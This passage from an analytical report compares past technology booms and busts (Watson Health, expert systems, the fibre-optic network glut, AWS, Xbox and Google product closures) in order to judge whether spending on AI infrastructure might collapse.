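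IBM kept Watson Health for another five years. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the unit's data and software businesses to Francisco Partners, an investment firm (Francisco Partners, 2022). Watson Health reportedly had about $1 billion in annual revenue but made no profit (SiliconANGLE, *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners*, 2022). The reported sale price was more than $1 billion (Ridley, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, 2022). If that price is right, IBM may have recovered only about a quarter of what it had paid for the four companies, and it had also covered the unit's losses.

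Much of the Watson Health business that IBM sold had come from Merge and Truven, and IBM kept the core Watson technology. Watson Health counts as an abandoned bet because IBM sold it, but the company continued to sell AI to other industries.

### From demonstration to ordinary use

Buyers in both periods saw impressive demonstrations and underestimated how hard the technology would be to use every day. Watson's demonstration was on quiz clues, which have short answers that the organisers already know. Cancer care was harder because a patient's record may be incomplete and changes with each test, and doctors can disagree about what to do next. Senator points out that even a program that solved medical diagnosis would help doctors only a little, because diagnosis is a small part of their job.

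The evidence on maintenance costs is less even. DEC's experience clearly shows that they can be high, but the only evidence from MD Anderson is that the program was not connected to the hospital's new records software. That failure may have reflected the hospital's management as much as the technology.

Suppliers reduced the burden on customers by doing more of the work themselves, which made the technology easier to sell. Trilogy, founded in 1990 by Stanford students, sold companies software that did roughly what XCON had done for DEC. It wrote the software in a common programming language, included much of the knowledge that customers would otherwise have had to enter, and sent consultants to help install it. By 1999 Trilogy had more than 800 employees.

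Current AI has largely passed the test of ordinary use. According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), more than a billion people use it, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, roughly 100 times the whole AI industry's revenue in 1990 after inflation. These figures don't show whether revenue covers the cost of building and running the models, so the comparison on costs remains open.

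### How little these cases can say about a rate

Historians don't agree on how many AI booms have failed. Senator counts two AI winters, one beginning in the mid-1970s and one in the late 1980s. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvy, 2018) likewise describes two booms and busts between 1956 and 1996. According to an article in *Communications of the ACM*, however, AI research grew steadily in the 1970s, and the only real winter began in the late 1980s.

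Suppose there were two booms and both ended in a bust. The observed bust rate would be 100%, but even if the true chance of a bust were only 50%, both would still end that way a quarter of the time. Adding Watson Health as a third failure would lower that probability to one in eight, but would mix one company's decision with the retreat of a whole industry. The count should also include the current boom as a censored case, since its outcome is not yet known.

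The lessons drawn from past technology bets also depend on which cases are chosen. Communications of the ACM compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, were developed in university and company laboratories, and reached the market through start-ups in the same period. One of the database start-ups was Oracle, now a hyperscaler. An investor in 1985 who considered AI's history of overpromising would have been right to avoid expert systems, but one who avoided all ambitious new software would have missed Oracle.

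Watson Health is the only multibillion-dollar corporate bet among these cases, so it adds one abandonment to the reference class for estimating how likely a single company is to quit. The expert systems boom adds one case to the estimate of whether spending will fall across an industry. Total investment in that boom was perhaps a few billion dollars, much of it from governments.

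## The fibre-optic network boom of 1996 to 2002

In the late 1990s American companies buried millions of miles of optical fibre, glass threads that carry data as pulses of light, because they expected internet traffic to grow far faster than it did. The industry more than doubled its yearly capital spending between 1996 and 2000. By 2003 it had halved that spending, and many of the companies had gone bankrupt.

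People often compare AI data centres with this boom because many companies built expensive infrastructure ahead of demand and paid for much of it with debt. The fibre-optic boom was also much closer in size to AI spending than the expert systems boom was. American network companies spent $118 billion in 2000 alone.

### Capex from peak to trough

*U.S. Broadband Investment Rebounded in 2017* (Brogan, 2018) adds up the capital spending of American phone, mobile and cable companies, without adjusting for inflation. Brogan wrote it for USTelecom, the broadband industry's trade association.

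| Year | Capex | Share of the 2000 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $55.3 billion | 47% |
| 1997 | $65.3 billion | 55% |
| 1998 | $72.1 billion | 61% |
| 1999 | $91.8 billion | 78% |
| 2000 | $118.1 billion | 100% |
| 2001 | $111.5 billion | 94% |
| 2002 | $72.0 billion | 61% |
| 2003 | $57.0 billion | 48% |
| 2004 | $57.5 billion | 49% |

Spending has never returned to its peak. The highest annual total since 2001 was $102.4 billion in 2022, according to USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024), and USTelecom's *Broadband Infrastructure* page gives $92.6 billion for 2025. The average for the boom years may be a fairer standard than a single bubble year. USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) puts that average at $85.6 billion, which was higher than the average of any later period until 2020–2024. By that measure the recovery took about two decades, and it would look slower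 still if adjusted for inflation.

Other data show a faster fall. Doms (2004), in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that listed telecom companies cut capex by 60%, from $121 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002. Doms found a 25% cut in 2001, whereas Brogan's total fell by 6% and a government survey showed a 7% fall. Doms suspected that the survey had missed much of the drop, because so many companies were slashing budgets or going bankrupt. If Brogan's figures are right, though, a forecaster at the end of 2001 would have seen only a small drop, and spending fell by 35% the following year.

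The size of the bust also depends on which companies are counted. The new local phone companies cut capital spending by nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002. But total investment in information technology by American businesses fell by only 17% in 2001, and by the end of 2003 it was within 4% of its level three years earlier. A forecaster who takes "technology investment around 2000" as a precedent for AI could therefore find either a severe bust or a fairly short one.

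### Why so many companies built networks

Local phone companies in most of the United States had been monopolies. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened their markets and required them to lease parts of their networks to competitors. Many new companies entered the market, hoping to rent what they needed and sell services to homes and businesses.

Spending rose most on long-haul networks, which carry data between cities. In 1990 four companies had nationwide fibre networks, and by 2000 ten did. According to Doms, the length of the country's fibre routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. Twenty long-haul companies served Chicago by 2000, up from about five in 1990. In Washington, companies dug so many trenches next to each other's cables that the mayor temporarily banned the work, as Gerena reported for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond.

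Each company had a reason to build a large network quickly. One network that reaches twenty cities is worth more than two separate networks that reach ten each, and each company hoped to finish before its rivals and win their customers. But only a few could succeed, so the industry as a whole built far too much.

Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that the boom and bust make sense only given these changes in regulation and technology, which made the market very hard to forecast. McCarthy of the New York Fed, in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, puts more weight on the companies' own judgement and concludes that excessive hopes of profit probably caused the surge in 2000. The two explanations are compatible, because optimists can choose a higher forecast when the range of plausible forecasts is wide.

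### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Building the networks looked safe especially because of an estimate that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. A 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi quoted the estimate from the chief scientist of UUNet, an internet network owned by the phone company WorldCom. The US Commerce Department repeated the figure in 1998. Dreazen found in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a Wall Street Journal article of September 2002, that WorldCom was the only source for it in the government's reports.

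Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, had been checking the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months with a colleague, Kerry Coffman. Odlyzko explains in *Internet growth* that traffic did grow that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when the web became popular with the public. Before and after that, it doubled about once a year.

In *Bytes and bits*, Odlyzko (2002) estimates that the main American internet networks carried about 1,500 terabytes in December 1996 and 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes in December 2000. If traffic had doubled every year, it would have grown 16-fold over those four years, to 24,000 terabytes that month. If it had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 25,000-fold, to more than 37 million terabytes.

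Odlyzko's evidence was partly indirect, because most internet companies kept their traffic secret, and his "doubling" covers any growth between 70% and 150% a year. But growth of 1,000% a year was far outside that range, and it would have led to implausible amounts of traffic. If traffic had kept growing at the 1995–1996 pace since the end of 1994, by the end of 2000 each of the world's internet users would have been receiving data around the clock at about 50 times the speed of a typical modem.

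UUNet's executives may not have meant to deceive anyone. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, says that between 1997 and 2001 they were mostly describing the capacity of their own network rather than traffic on the whole internet. But in September 2000 UUNet's chief operating officer told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

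The claim influenced how companies justified their plans. In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the long-haul company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that fibre supply could not keep up with demand. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, repeated a similar figure in a book, but two years later he told Dreazen that there had never been enough traffic to justify so many networks. Odlyzko and Coffman had published their lower estimate in 1998, so companies could have found it before doing most of their building.

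### More capacity from each fibre

Engineers were meanwhile finding ways to send much more data through each fibre. Before 1996 a fibre carried a single beam of light. A technique called dense wavelength division multiplexing then let it carry many beams, each of a different colour. According to Doms, the best system in 1996 sent eight beams through a fibre and carried 20 gigabits per second, and by 2000 the best system sent 160 beams and carried 400 gigabits per second.

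The capacity of the best fibre links grew 20-fold in four years, while Odlyzko's estimates imply that traffic grew 13- to 23-fold. In principle, companies could have carried most of the extra traffic on the fibre they already had in 1996 by replacing the equipment at each end. They also more than doubled the length of their routes. If every route had kept the same number of fibres and used the best equipment, total capacity would have grown about 45-fold. Few routes had the best equipment, so actual capacity grew less, but companies could add more later without digging.

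### Falling prices, closed credit and bankruptcy

With so much spare capacity, companies undercut each other. Dreazen reports that the price of moving data fell by an average of 65% in each of the two years to 2002. To keep its revenue steady, a company had to carry almost three times as much data each year, but traffic was only doubling. Over two years, a company that kept its market share would have carried four times as much data at about 12% of the old price, so its revenue would have fallen by roughly half.

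Its interest payments would not have fallen. Noam (2006) puts the debt that the telecom industry built up worldwide at more than $1 trillion. New companies that spent more than they earned needed fresh loans or share sales every year, and when investors stopped providing the money, these companies had to stop building. By September 2002, according to Dreazen, the glut was so large that a new fibre company would find it virtually impossible to raise funds, however good its plan. Bankruptcy did not remove the excess capacity. A company that came out of bankruptcy with its debts cancelled could charge even less than before, which put pressure on rivals that were still repaying their debts.

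Some equipment makers had also lent their customers the money to buy from them. A supplier that sells equipment on credit can report the sale before it is paid, but if the customer fails, the supplier loses both the loan and a buyer. Lucent, then the largest American maker of phone equipment, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a new local carrier, which went bankrupt in April 2001. During a boom, such loans make demand look stronger than it is, and afterwards they spread the losses to suppliers.

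Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, went bankrupt in January 2002, even though its forecast of demand had been about right. *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Odlyzko, 2023) reports, based on lawsuits, that the company had planned for traffic to double every year. Its mistake was to assume that rivals would struggle to get the special undersea fibre, ships and permits. Competitors who expected much faster growth got all three and built cables too. Global Crossing had also expanded into networks on land, and later engaged in what Odlyzko calls accounting "shenanigans". Still, its history suggests that a company that forecasts demand correctly can fail because its competitors overestimate it.

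WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, after admitting to false accounts. The fraud makes it harder to tell how much excess fibre contributed to its failure. It also hid the industry's condition from outsiders. Odlyzko (2008) argues in *Technology manias* that creative accounting delayed the collapse by about a year after insiders could see that demand was too low.

Level 3 survived, although its shares lost more than 95% of their value. A group that included Warren Buffett invested $500 million in 2002, and Level 3 began buying weaker competitors.

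### What happened to the internet and the fibre

Internet traffic roughly doubled again in 2001, to 40,000–70,000 terabytes a month, while the companies that carried it were cutting their budgets. Low prices for data transmission ruined many network companies but benefited their customers. American output per hour of work grew by 3.1% a year between 1995 and 2003, compared with 1.4% over the previous two decades. Doms took this faster growth as a sign that businesses outside the telecom and internet industries had generally not wasted their technology spending.

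In 2002 only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States was in use, according to an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography that Dreazen quotes. The rest was "dark", meaning that it carried no light. This figure overstates the waste, because digging a trench costs far more than adding another fibre to the cable. Suppose a route costs $10 million to dig and each fibre in it costs $20,000. A company that lays 100 fibres and uses three has left 97% of its fibre dark, but the dark fibre accounts for only 16% of its costs. Doms concluded that laying spare fibre had not been irrational. It was much harder to justify twenty companies each digging a separate route into Chicago.

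In 2023, Odlyzko's impression was that companies had never used much of the fibre laid around 2000, because better fibre came on the market. They had often buried four pipes and put cable in only one, and in some cases they later pulled the new fibre through the empty pipes. He did not claim to have solid data and asked other engineers for it. The dark fibre is often said to have later carried the modern internet, and some of it presumably did. In 2008, Odlyzko had estimated that about $100 billion was wasted on long-haul fibre, apart from some indirect benefits.

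Spending recovered least. Noam wrote in 2006 that the industry had stabilised in 2004, but feared that booms and busts would become common. So far they have not in the United States, where network capex never fell by more than about 9% in a year between 2004 and 2025. The industry settled into steady spending well below its peak while traffic kept growing.

### How closely AI data centres resemble the fibre networks

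As with fibre in the 1990s, several companies are now building similar infrastructure for the same expected demand, and the technology is becoming more efficient as they build. If better chips and software allow one data centre to do the work of ten, the owners will have built too many unless customers use far more AI. So far, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have kept rising, so use must have grown faster than prices fell. That is good evidence of demand, but the worst price falls for fibre came only after most of the networks were finished.

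Data centres don't appear to have an equivalent of dark fibre. In October 2025 Microsoft said it expected to be short of computing capacity until at least the middle of 2026. Spare fibre was cheap, but chips make up much of the cost of an AI data centre, so a company has little reason to buy 30 times as many as it needs. But a shortage today is weak evidence about the future. In 1997 UUNet's chief scientist said that demand would "far outstrip supply for the foreseeable future". Full use doesn't guarantee profit, because a chip can be busy training a model that never earns back its cost.

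The biggest physical difference between fibre networks and AI data centres is how long the assets last. Fibre can work for decades, while in 2025 the large cloud companies generally assumed in their accounts that servers last five or six years. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, list uncertainty about useful lives among the risks for data-centre developers, since chips that become obsolete sooner have less time to earn back their cost.

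The short life of AI equipment would make a bust worse for investors, because the equipment they were left with would quickly lose its value. The contrast with fibre is only partial, though, because better glass made some of the old fibre obsolete too, and the trenches and pipes lasted longest. The parts of a data centre most like those trenches and pipes are the building and its power connection, which a new owner could use for new chips.

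The short life of AI chips is partly reassuring for a forecast of spending. Network companies had so much spare fibre that they could stop laying it for years and still carry more traffic. An owner of $500 billion of chips that last five years has to spend about $100 billion a year to keep its capacity constant. If demand for AI holds up, companies can't cut their spending to almost nothing for long. They could still cut it by half, since much of today's spending adds capacity rather than replacing old chips.

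Suppliers are supporting some of their customers again. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, owns shares in the neocloud CoreWeave. In 2025 it also agreed to buy, until 2032, computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. Unlike Lucent's loans, shares don't have to be repaid, so they are less likely to push the customer into bankruptcy. But a fall in demand would hurt Nvidia's chip sales and could also oblige it to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity. Wang and Chen treat such circular financing as a danger if it becomes large relative to the whole market, but do not claim that it already has.

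Someone who expects AI spending to collapse can argue that companies in the fibre boom built more than demand could support, even though that demand was real and doubling every year. To overbuild, they needed only to overestimate its growth and ignore what their rivals were building. All five kinds of telecom company that Doms studied, including established local phone companies and mobile operators, raised their capex up to 2000 and had cut it sharply by 2002. AI companies' budgets could fall together in the same way, since these companies also serve much the same market.

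Someone who expects AI spending to last can reply that the fibre companies that fell furthest were new businesses funded by debt, while the hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses. Those profits protect the hyperscalers from a sudden loss of credit, but they could still decide that the investment is no longer worthwhile. The neoclouds have little such protection and look much more like the fibre start-ups. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes a possible outcome between these two views, in which customers benefit from AI but competition keeps its builders from earning enough to cover what they spent. Much the same happened to the owners of the fibre networks, and their capex still fell by half.

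## Amazon's cloud and Microsoft's Xbox, two loss-making bets that were kept

In 2006 many investors wanted Amazon to focus on its shop again and stop spending on a plan to rent out computers. Microsoft's games division lost about $6.4 billion in six years before it made an annual profit. Both companies carried on and ended up with large businesses.

Companies may have faced growing losses and impatient investors even in bets they kept, though these look like warnings in the history of a failed bet. Waymo is one kept bet to check, but more is known about how Amazon's cloud and Microsoft's Xbox turned out because they are older.

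### Amazon starts renting out computers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells computing power and data storage over the internet, and customers pay for what they use instead of buying servers. According to GeekWire, the idea took shape in 2003, when Amazon investigated why its software projects were taking so long. Its engineers were spending months building storage and databases from scratch, and managers guessed that other companies had the same problem. Amazon launched the storage service in March 2006 and the computing service that August, at 10 cents an hour.

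That November, BusinessWeek put "Jeff Bezos' risky bet" on its cover and added that Wall Street wanted Bezos "to mind the store", as quoted by Lokmat Times. News Quantified, repeating figures from the article, reports that Amazon's technology spending had risen 52% that year and its shares had fallen 20%. One analyst told BusinessWeek that investments such as AWS were "probably more of a distraction than anything else", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ten years on, Jeff Bezos’ ‘risky bet’ on Amazon Web Services* (2016).

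The doubts were reasonable. Amazon's retail business was barely profitable, and even Bezos expected little direct return from AWS in the near term, according to CIO Insight's *Amazon at Your Service*. One attraction of AWS was that outside customers would use spare capacity in Amazon's existing data centres.

In Amazon's 2022 letter to shareholders, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that people inside and outside the company questioned the spending on AWS in 2008, when the business was small and a recession had begun. He said Amazon continued because it had a head start on competitors and wanted to extend it. Jassy had run AWS and was writing 15 years later, so he had an incentive to remember the decision as far-sighted.

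### Paying for the data centres

AWS has to pay for land, buildings and servers 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers, as Jassy explains in Amazon's 2026 letter. A fast-growing cloud business can therefore run short of cash even if every data centre pays off. Suppose each dollar of equipment brings in 40 cents a year for five years, starting the year after purchase. A company that buys $1 billion of equipment in the first year, $2 billion in the second and $4 billion in the third will spend $4 billion in the third year and take in only $1.2 billion, although each dollar spent eventually brings in two.

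AWS was cheap at first, however. Three years after the launch, its sales were running at only $58 million a year. In 2007 the computing service had 14 engineers in a small office in Cape Town. When capacity ran low one day, their manager told them to shut down their test machines to keep the service going until more servers arrived. Amazon was adding servers as customers filled the existing ones, whereas the fibre companies had buried cable that nobody would need for years. If demand had disappeared in 2008, Amazon could have stopped without a huge loss.

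By 2015 the sums were much larger. Amazon's capex that year was $4.6 billion, not counting leased equipment, and most of the technology portion went to AWS. But by then Amazon had nine years of evidence that customers wanted the service.

### What the first separate accounts showed

Amazon published separate results for AWS for the first time in April 2015. The table combines figures from Channel Futures, Fortune (2015) and SiliconANGLE.

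| Period | AWS sales | AWS operating profit | Profit as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $3.1 billion | $673 million | 22% |
| 2014 | $4.6 billion | $660 million | 14% |
| First quarter of 2015 | $1.57 billion | $265 million | 17% |
| All of 2015 | $7.9 billion | $1.9 billion | 24% |

In the first quarter of 2015, AWS brought in 7% of Amazon's sales but made about as much operating profit as the whole company, which earned $255 million. Amazon's shares rose 15% on the news. Dave Schappell, who helped plan AWS before leaving in 2004, told GeekWire he had assumed for years that AWS was losing billions.

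Nine months earlier, three firms had downgraded Amazon's shares and at least eight others had cut their price targets because they were unsure when Bezos's spending would pay off (Fortune, 2014). The firms couldn't have known that AWS was already profitable. They were also objecting to all of Amazon's spending, including its spending on a smartphone that it launched in June 2014 and stopped selling the next year.

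AWS must have lost money at the start, when it had staff but no revenue, but Amazon has never published how much. AWS could also have reported an operating profit in 2014 while using more cash than it brought in, because companies spread the cost of a server over its working life when they calculate operating profit.

AWS also kept cutting its prices, and had done so 51 times by January 2016, according to Datamation. In the last quarter of 2014, customers' use of AWS grew by about 90%, according to Amazon's annual report, while sales grew by 47%, so Amazon was earning about 23% less per unit of use than a year before. Fibre prices had fallen much faster, and traffic did not grow enough to make up for it.

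AWS stayed profitable despite the lower prices, so its own cost per unit must have been falling, partly because customers shared its machines. Bezos wrote in the same report that companies with their own data centres almost always used less than 20% of their capacity. Ten companies that each own 100 servers, but keep only 20 busy on average, have 1,000 servers between them. The companies are unlikely to all be busy at once, so a shared pool of perhaps 400 servers might do the same work.

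AWS now has sales of nearly $129 billion a year.

### The losses on the first Xbox

Microsoft launched the Xbox console in November 2001 to compete with Sony's PlayStation 2. It sold each console at a loss and hoped to make the money back on games and online services. Its engineers had taken the Xbox from idea to shops in only 20 months, so they used standard parts, including an expensive hard disk, instead of designing chips that would become cheaper over time. When the price dropped to $299, each console cost about $425 to make, according to GamesBeat's *The making of the Xbox*.

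Microsoft did not publish separate results for the Xbox, and estimates of its losses differ. Insiders told GamesBeat that it had lost $3.7 billion by 2005. Directions on Microsoft (2006), a firm that analyses the company, put the loss at $3–4 billion. GamesBeat's *A decade later, the former chief Xbox officer revisits his critical decisions* gives $5–7 billion. The lower estimates are easier to believe because the division that included the Xbox lost $3.1 billion in the four years to June 2005. For the Xbox to have lost $5–7 billion, the division's other products would have had to earn $2–4 billion, or other parts of Microsoft would have had to bear much of the cost.

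The table gives the division's results from Microsoft's *Note 21-Segment Information*, Microsoft (2005) and Microsoft's *Notes to Financial Statements*. The division also sold products such as PC games and keyboards, and from 2006 the figures include phone software and the Zune music player.

| Year to June | Division's operating result | Loss as a share of the rest of Microsoft's profit |
|---|---|---|
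| 2002 | −$0.87 billion | 7% |
| 2003 | −$0.94 billion | 9% |
| 2004 | −$0.89 billion | 9% |
| 2005 | −$0.36 billion | 2% |
| 2006 | −$1.33 billion | 7% |
| 2007 | −$2.02 billion | 10% |
| 2008 | +$0.27 billion | No loss |

Early 2003 would have been a natural time to predict that Microsoft would abandon the Xbox. Directions on Microsoft (2003) reported that the division's quarterly loss had just grown from $177 million to $348 million. The Xbox had its best month ever in December, but Microsoft lost money on each console, so strong sales increased the loss. The company planned to spend another $2 billion over five years and had given no date for making a profit.

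### A billion dollars for faulty consoles

Microsoft replaced the Xbox with the Xbox 360 in late 2005. Peter Moore, who then ran the business, later said Microsoft had ended the first console early because "we were losing money right left and center", according to GamesRadar+. Microsoft abandoned that console after four years but stayed in the console business and tried again with a better design. Whether it kept its bet therefore depends on whether the bet was the first console or selling consoles in general. The broader definition is closer to what Microsoft was trying to do, but it is also the one under which the Xbox counts as a success.

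According to GameSpot's history of the Xbox 360, Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft, wanted tighter control of costs for this second console. But many of the new consoles broke down, showing three flashing red lights. In July 2007 Microsoft extended the warranty for this fault to three years and took a charge of $1.05–1.15 billion (Microsoft, 2007).

Without the charge, the division would have lost about $1 billion that year, less than the year before. Robbie Bach, the head of the division, had promised in July 2006 that it would be profitable in the year to June 2008, according to GameSpot's *Microsoft's game division suffers $1.89B shortfall*. The division did make a profit that year, which Boyer (2008) reported as $426 million and Microsoft's later accounts put at $267 million. Bach's promise could be checked because it named a year, unlike the general assurances that GM's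 executives gave about Cruise.

### Why Microsoft stayed

Gates worried that Sony would dominate home entertainment. GamesBeat reports that he saw strategic value in stopping Sony and in building a second outlet for Microsoft's software beyond office work, and that he expected the contest to last two decades.

Microsoft could also easily afford the losses. GamesBeat reported that the company was generating $4 billion of cash every six months, about as much as the division had lost in four years. The division's loss never exceeded 10% of the profit from the rest of Microsoft, a much lighter burden than Reality Labs has been for Meta.

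The number of players was also growing. By 2005 Microsoft had shipped 22 million consoles and its online service, Xbox Live, had doubled to 2 million subscribers, according to Microsoft (2005). The PlayStation 2 had sold more than 90 million, so the Xbox was a distant second, but GameSpot says its share of the American and European markets was higher than Microsoft had expected. Three years later Xbox Live had 12 million members, according to Microsoft's 2008 annual report.

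By 2011 the games business was earning more than $1 billion a year, GamesBeat reported. Ed Fries, who had run Microsoft's game studios, said of the early losses, "I'd say we spent $4 billion building the Xbox brand". People can say that about any loss once the business has recovered, and it would not have helped anyone judge the bet in 2003.

### The console business since 2023

Microsoft's commitment to consoles has weakened. Fortune (2023) reported that in May 2023 Phil Spencer, then the head of Xbox, admitted Microsoft had lost the console war to Sony and Nintendo. Spencer said 90% of players were already committed to a console, so even great games would not win many of them over.

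Microsoft has since focused more on games that run on any machine. It bought the publisher Activision Blizzard for about $69 billion in 2023, and in 2024 it began releasing some of its Xbox games on PlayStation and Nintendo consoles. Xbox hardware revenue fell by about a quarter in the year to June 2025. In 2025 Microsoft raised American console prices twice, but announced that it was developing new consoles with the chip designer AMD.

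The Xbox hardware bet is therefore a censored case, meaning that its final outcome is not yet known. Microsoft could still stop making consoles, more than twenty years after its losses on them looked most alarming.

### Warning signs in bets that survived

An observer could have made a good argument for abandonment in either case:

| Reason to expect abandonment | AWS | Xbox |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the sponsor's main business | A shop renting out computers | A software company making hardware |
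| Doubts about the spending | Analysts in 2006, some staff in 2008 | Industry observers, who were astonished by the losses |
| No early prospect of profit | Bezos expected little return in the near term | No date for a profit in early 2003 |
| Large or growing losses | Unknown to outsiders | Six years of losses |
| A dominant rival | None at first | Sony |
| An expensive failure | None comparable | Over $1 billion for faulty consoles |

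Use of AWS and the Xbox grew. This is the most useful difference between them and the bets that failed, partly because outsiders could see some of the growth at the time. Microsoft published its console and subscriber numbers. Amazon disclosed little about AWS, but Netflix began moving its streaming service there in 2009 even though it competed with Amazon in video. The Segway and Horizon Worlds never came close to the level of use their sponsors had planned for.

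Falling unit costs also helped, but they were harder for outsiders to see. Amazon might have cut AWS's prices because its costs were falling, or because it was willing to lose money to gain customers. The first Xbox never became cheap enough to make, so Microsoft had to design another console.

Strategic fear and a rich parent company explain less about why companies keep such bets. Uber had good reason to fear driverless cars but still gave up its self-driving unit. Microsoft was rich enough to keep making phones, and it feared Apple and Google at least as much as it had feared Sony. But in 2015 it wrote off $7.6 billion, mostly on the phone business it had bought from Nokia a year earlier, and it later left the market. Amazon was not especially rich when it launched AWS, but the service started small enough that this mattered little.

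### Two winners picked afterwards

This section covers AWS and the Xbox because they are known to have lasted, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies keep such bets. Neither fully fits the definition of a kept bet, either. Investors clearly objected to AWS, but nobody outside Amazon knows how much it lost. The Xbox's losses are well documented, but it is less clear how many investors wanted Microsoft to close it.

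Other companies made the same bet on cloud computing and gave up. Hewlett Packard Enterprise closed its public cloud in January 2016 because it couldn't keep up, according to SiliconANGLE. Amazon has also dropped many of its own ideas, including its bookshops and its health service, Amazon Care.

Jassy now cites AWS as a precedent for Amazon's AI spending. In an interview that Amazon published, he said the first wave of AWS had the same pattern of heavy capex followed a few years later by strong cash flow. AWS did follow that pattern, but the fibre companies also spent heavily in advance, and many of them never got the revenue they expected.

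## How often technology bets are abandoned in counted samples

Estimating how often companies abandon a technology requires a list of both abandoned and continued projects, preferably with many more cases than the eight robotaxi sponsors. Researchers have compiled lists of Google's products, American nuclear reactors, major innovations and whole industries on the stock market. The Google and reactor lists record which projects their sponsors ended, while the other two record how share prices moved.

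### Google's products up to 2013

*Predicting Google closures*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, covers 350 Google products, from the search engine to small add-ons for other software. By April 2013, Google had closed 123 of them, or 35%, including a few whose closures were announced but had not yet taken effect. An earlier count by Weber found 90 closures among 251 products, or 36%. Branwen used that count as a source, so the similar rate is not independent confirmation.

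The 35% mixes products that had existed for a few weeks with others that had existed for 15 years. Branwen's estimate of the median life, 2,824 days or about 7.7 years, allows for this. If the hazard rate h were constant, half of all products would survive that long:

(1 − h)^7.73 = 0.5, so h ≈ 8.6% a year

A cruder calculation gives nearly the same answer. The 350 products had existed for an average of 1,511 days, or about 1,450 product-years in total. Dividing the 123 closures by that total gives 8.5% a year. At the earlier estimate of 8.6% a year, Google would close about 36% of its new products within five years.

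The 8.6% figure is rough, partly because the median is uncertain. The median's 95% lower limit is 2,095 days, which would mean a hazard of about 11% a year, and Google had closed too few products for Branwen to calculate an upper limit. Young products also closed more often than old ones, so a constant 8.6% is too low for a new product and too high for one that has lasted a decade.

The risk of closure varied by date as well as by age. Closures clustered in late 2011 and 2012, after Larry Page became chief executive and said he wanted "more wood behind fewer arrows". Branwen thought this looked like a one-time purge. If so, the 8.6% figure partly reflects one executive's decision and overstates the risk in ordinary years.

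Branwen also found that social products, such as networks for sharing with friends, had about 1.9 times the hazard of being shut down of otherwise similar products, with a 95% range of 1.2 to 3.2. Products that earned money directly seemed a little safer, but the data were too weak to rule out no difference. Knowing a product's type only slightly improved guesses about whether it was still open. Branwen's chosen model was right for 72% of the products used to build it, compared with 65% for guessing that every product was still open.

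The best predictor in the model was popularity, measured by how many web pages mentioned a product. Branwen distrusted it because the page counts dated from April 2013, after many of the products had closed. A low count might have signalled coming failure or resulted from the closure. Statisticians call it leakage when a model learns from information that a forecaster would not have had. Branwen had already made a more obvious version of the mistake by leaving the products' end dates in the data, and that model classified all but eight of the 350 products correctly.

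The sample's main weakness for judging large bets is that it consists mostly of software from one company, Google. Only ten of the products were physical objects, and Branwen later thought it would have been better to exclude them. Google could also start or close many of the others at little cost, so they were much smaller commitments than a bet worth billions.

### Fifteen forecasts and how they turned out

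Branwen published the chance that each of 15 products would survive until March 2018, once from the statistical model and once from personal judgement. Few studies of abandonment include forecasts that anyone can check. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the product survived and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. The model gave Gmail a 96% chance of surviving, and Gmail survived, which adds (0.96 − 1)² = 0.0016 to the sum before averaging. FeedBurner, a service for distributing blog posts, also survived, but the model had given it a 43% chance, which adds 0.32.

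Branwen counted 14 of the 15 products as survivors, all except Glass. The table also shows the scores with Glass counted as a survivor, because Google was selling a workplace edition at the time.

| Forecast | Score with Glass closed | Score with Glass surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 0.083 | 0.10 |
| Branwen's judgement | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 65% for every product | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 100% for every product | 0.067 | 0 |

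The model and Branwen both did much better than a flat 65% forecast for every product, 65% being the share of all 350 products that were still open in 2013. But a forecaster who had called all 15 products certain to survive would have beaten both. Most of the 15 were prominent products such as Search, Gmail and Chrome, so the average for everything Google had ever launched was a poor starting point. This is a good argument for a narrow reference class, but it also means that the 15 forecasts were an easy test.

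Branwen's judgement was most useful for Analytics, Chrome, Calendar and Docs. The model gave them a 63% to 76% chance of survival, while Branwen gave them 95% or more because Google's advertising or office software depended on several of them. The model did better on Blogger, which Branwen had thought was slowly dying. With only 15 products, the difference between 0.083 and 0.074 is too small to show whether judgement or statistics predicts better.

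How one product is classified can noticeably change a model's score, as happened with Glass. The model's estimate of Glass's chance of surviving was 37%. Branwen put it at 50%, noting its fame and Google's enthusiasm but also the difficulty of making hardware that people wear. Counting the workplace edition as survival makes the model's score worse by about a fifth but leaves Branwen's unchanged, because a 50% forecast earns the same score either way. The 37% was also odd, because Branwen's calculations put Glass's risk at a tenth of the average, the same as for Google Scholar, yet Scholar's estimated chance of survival was 92%.

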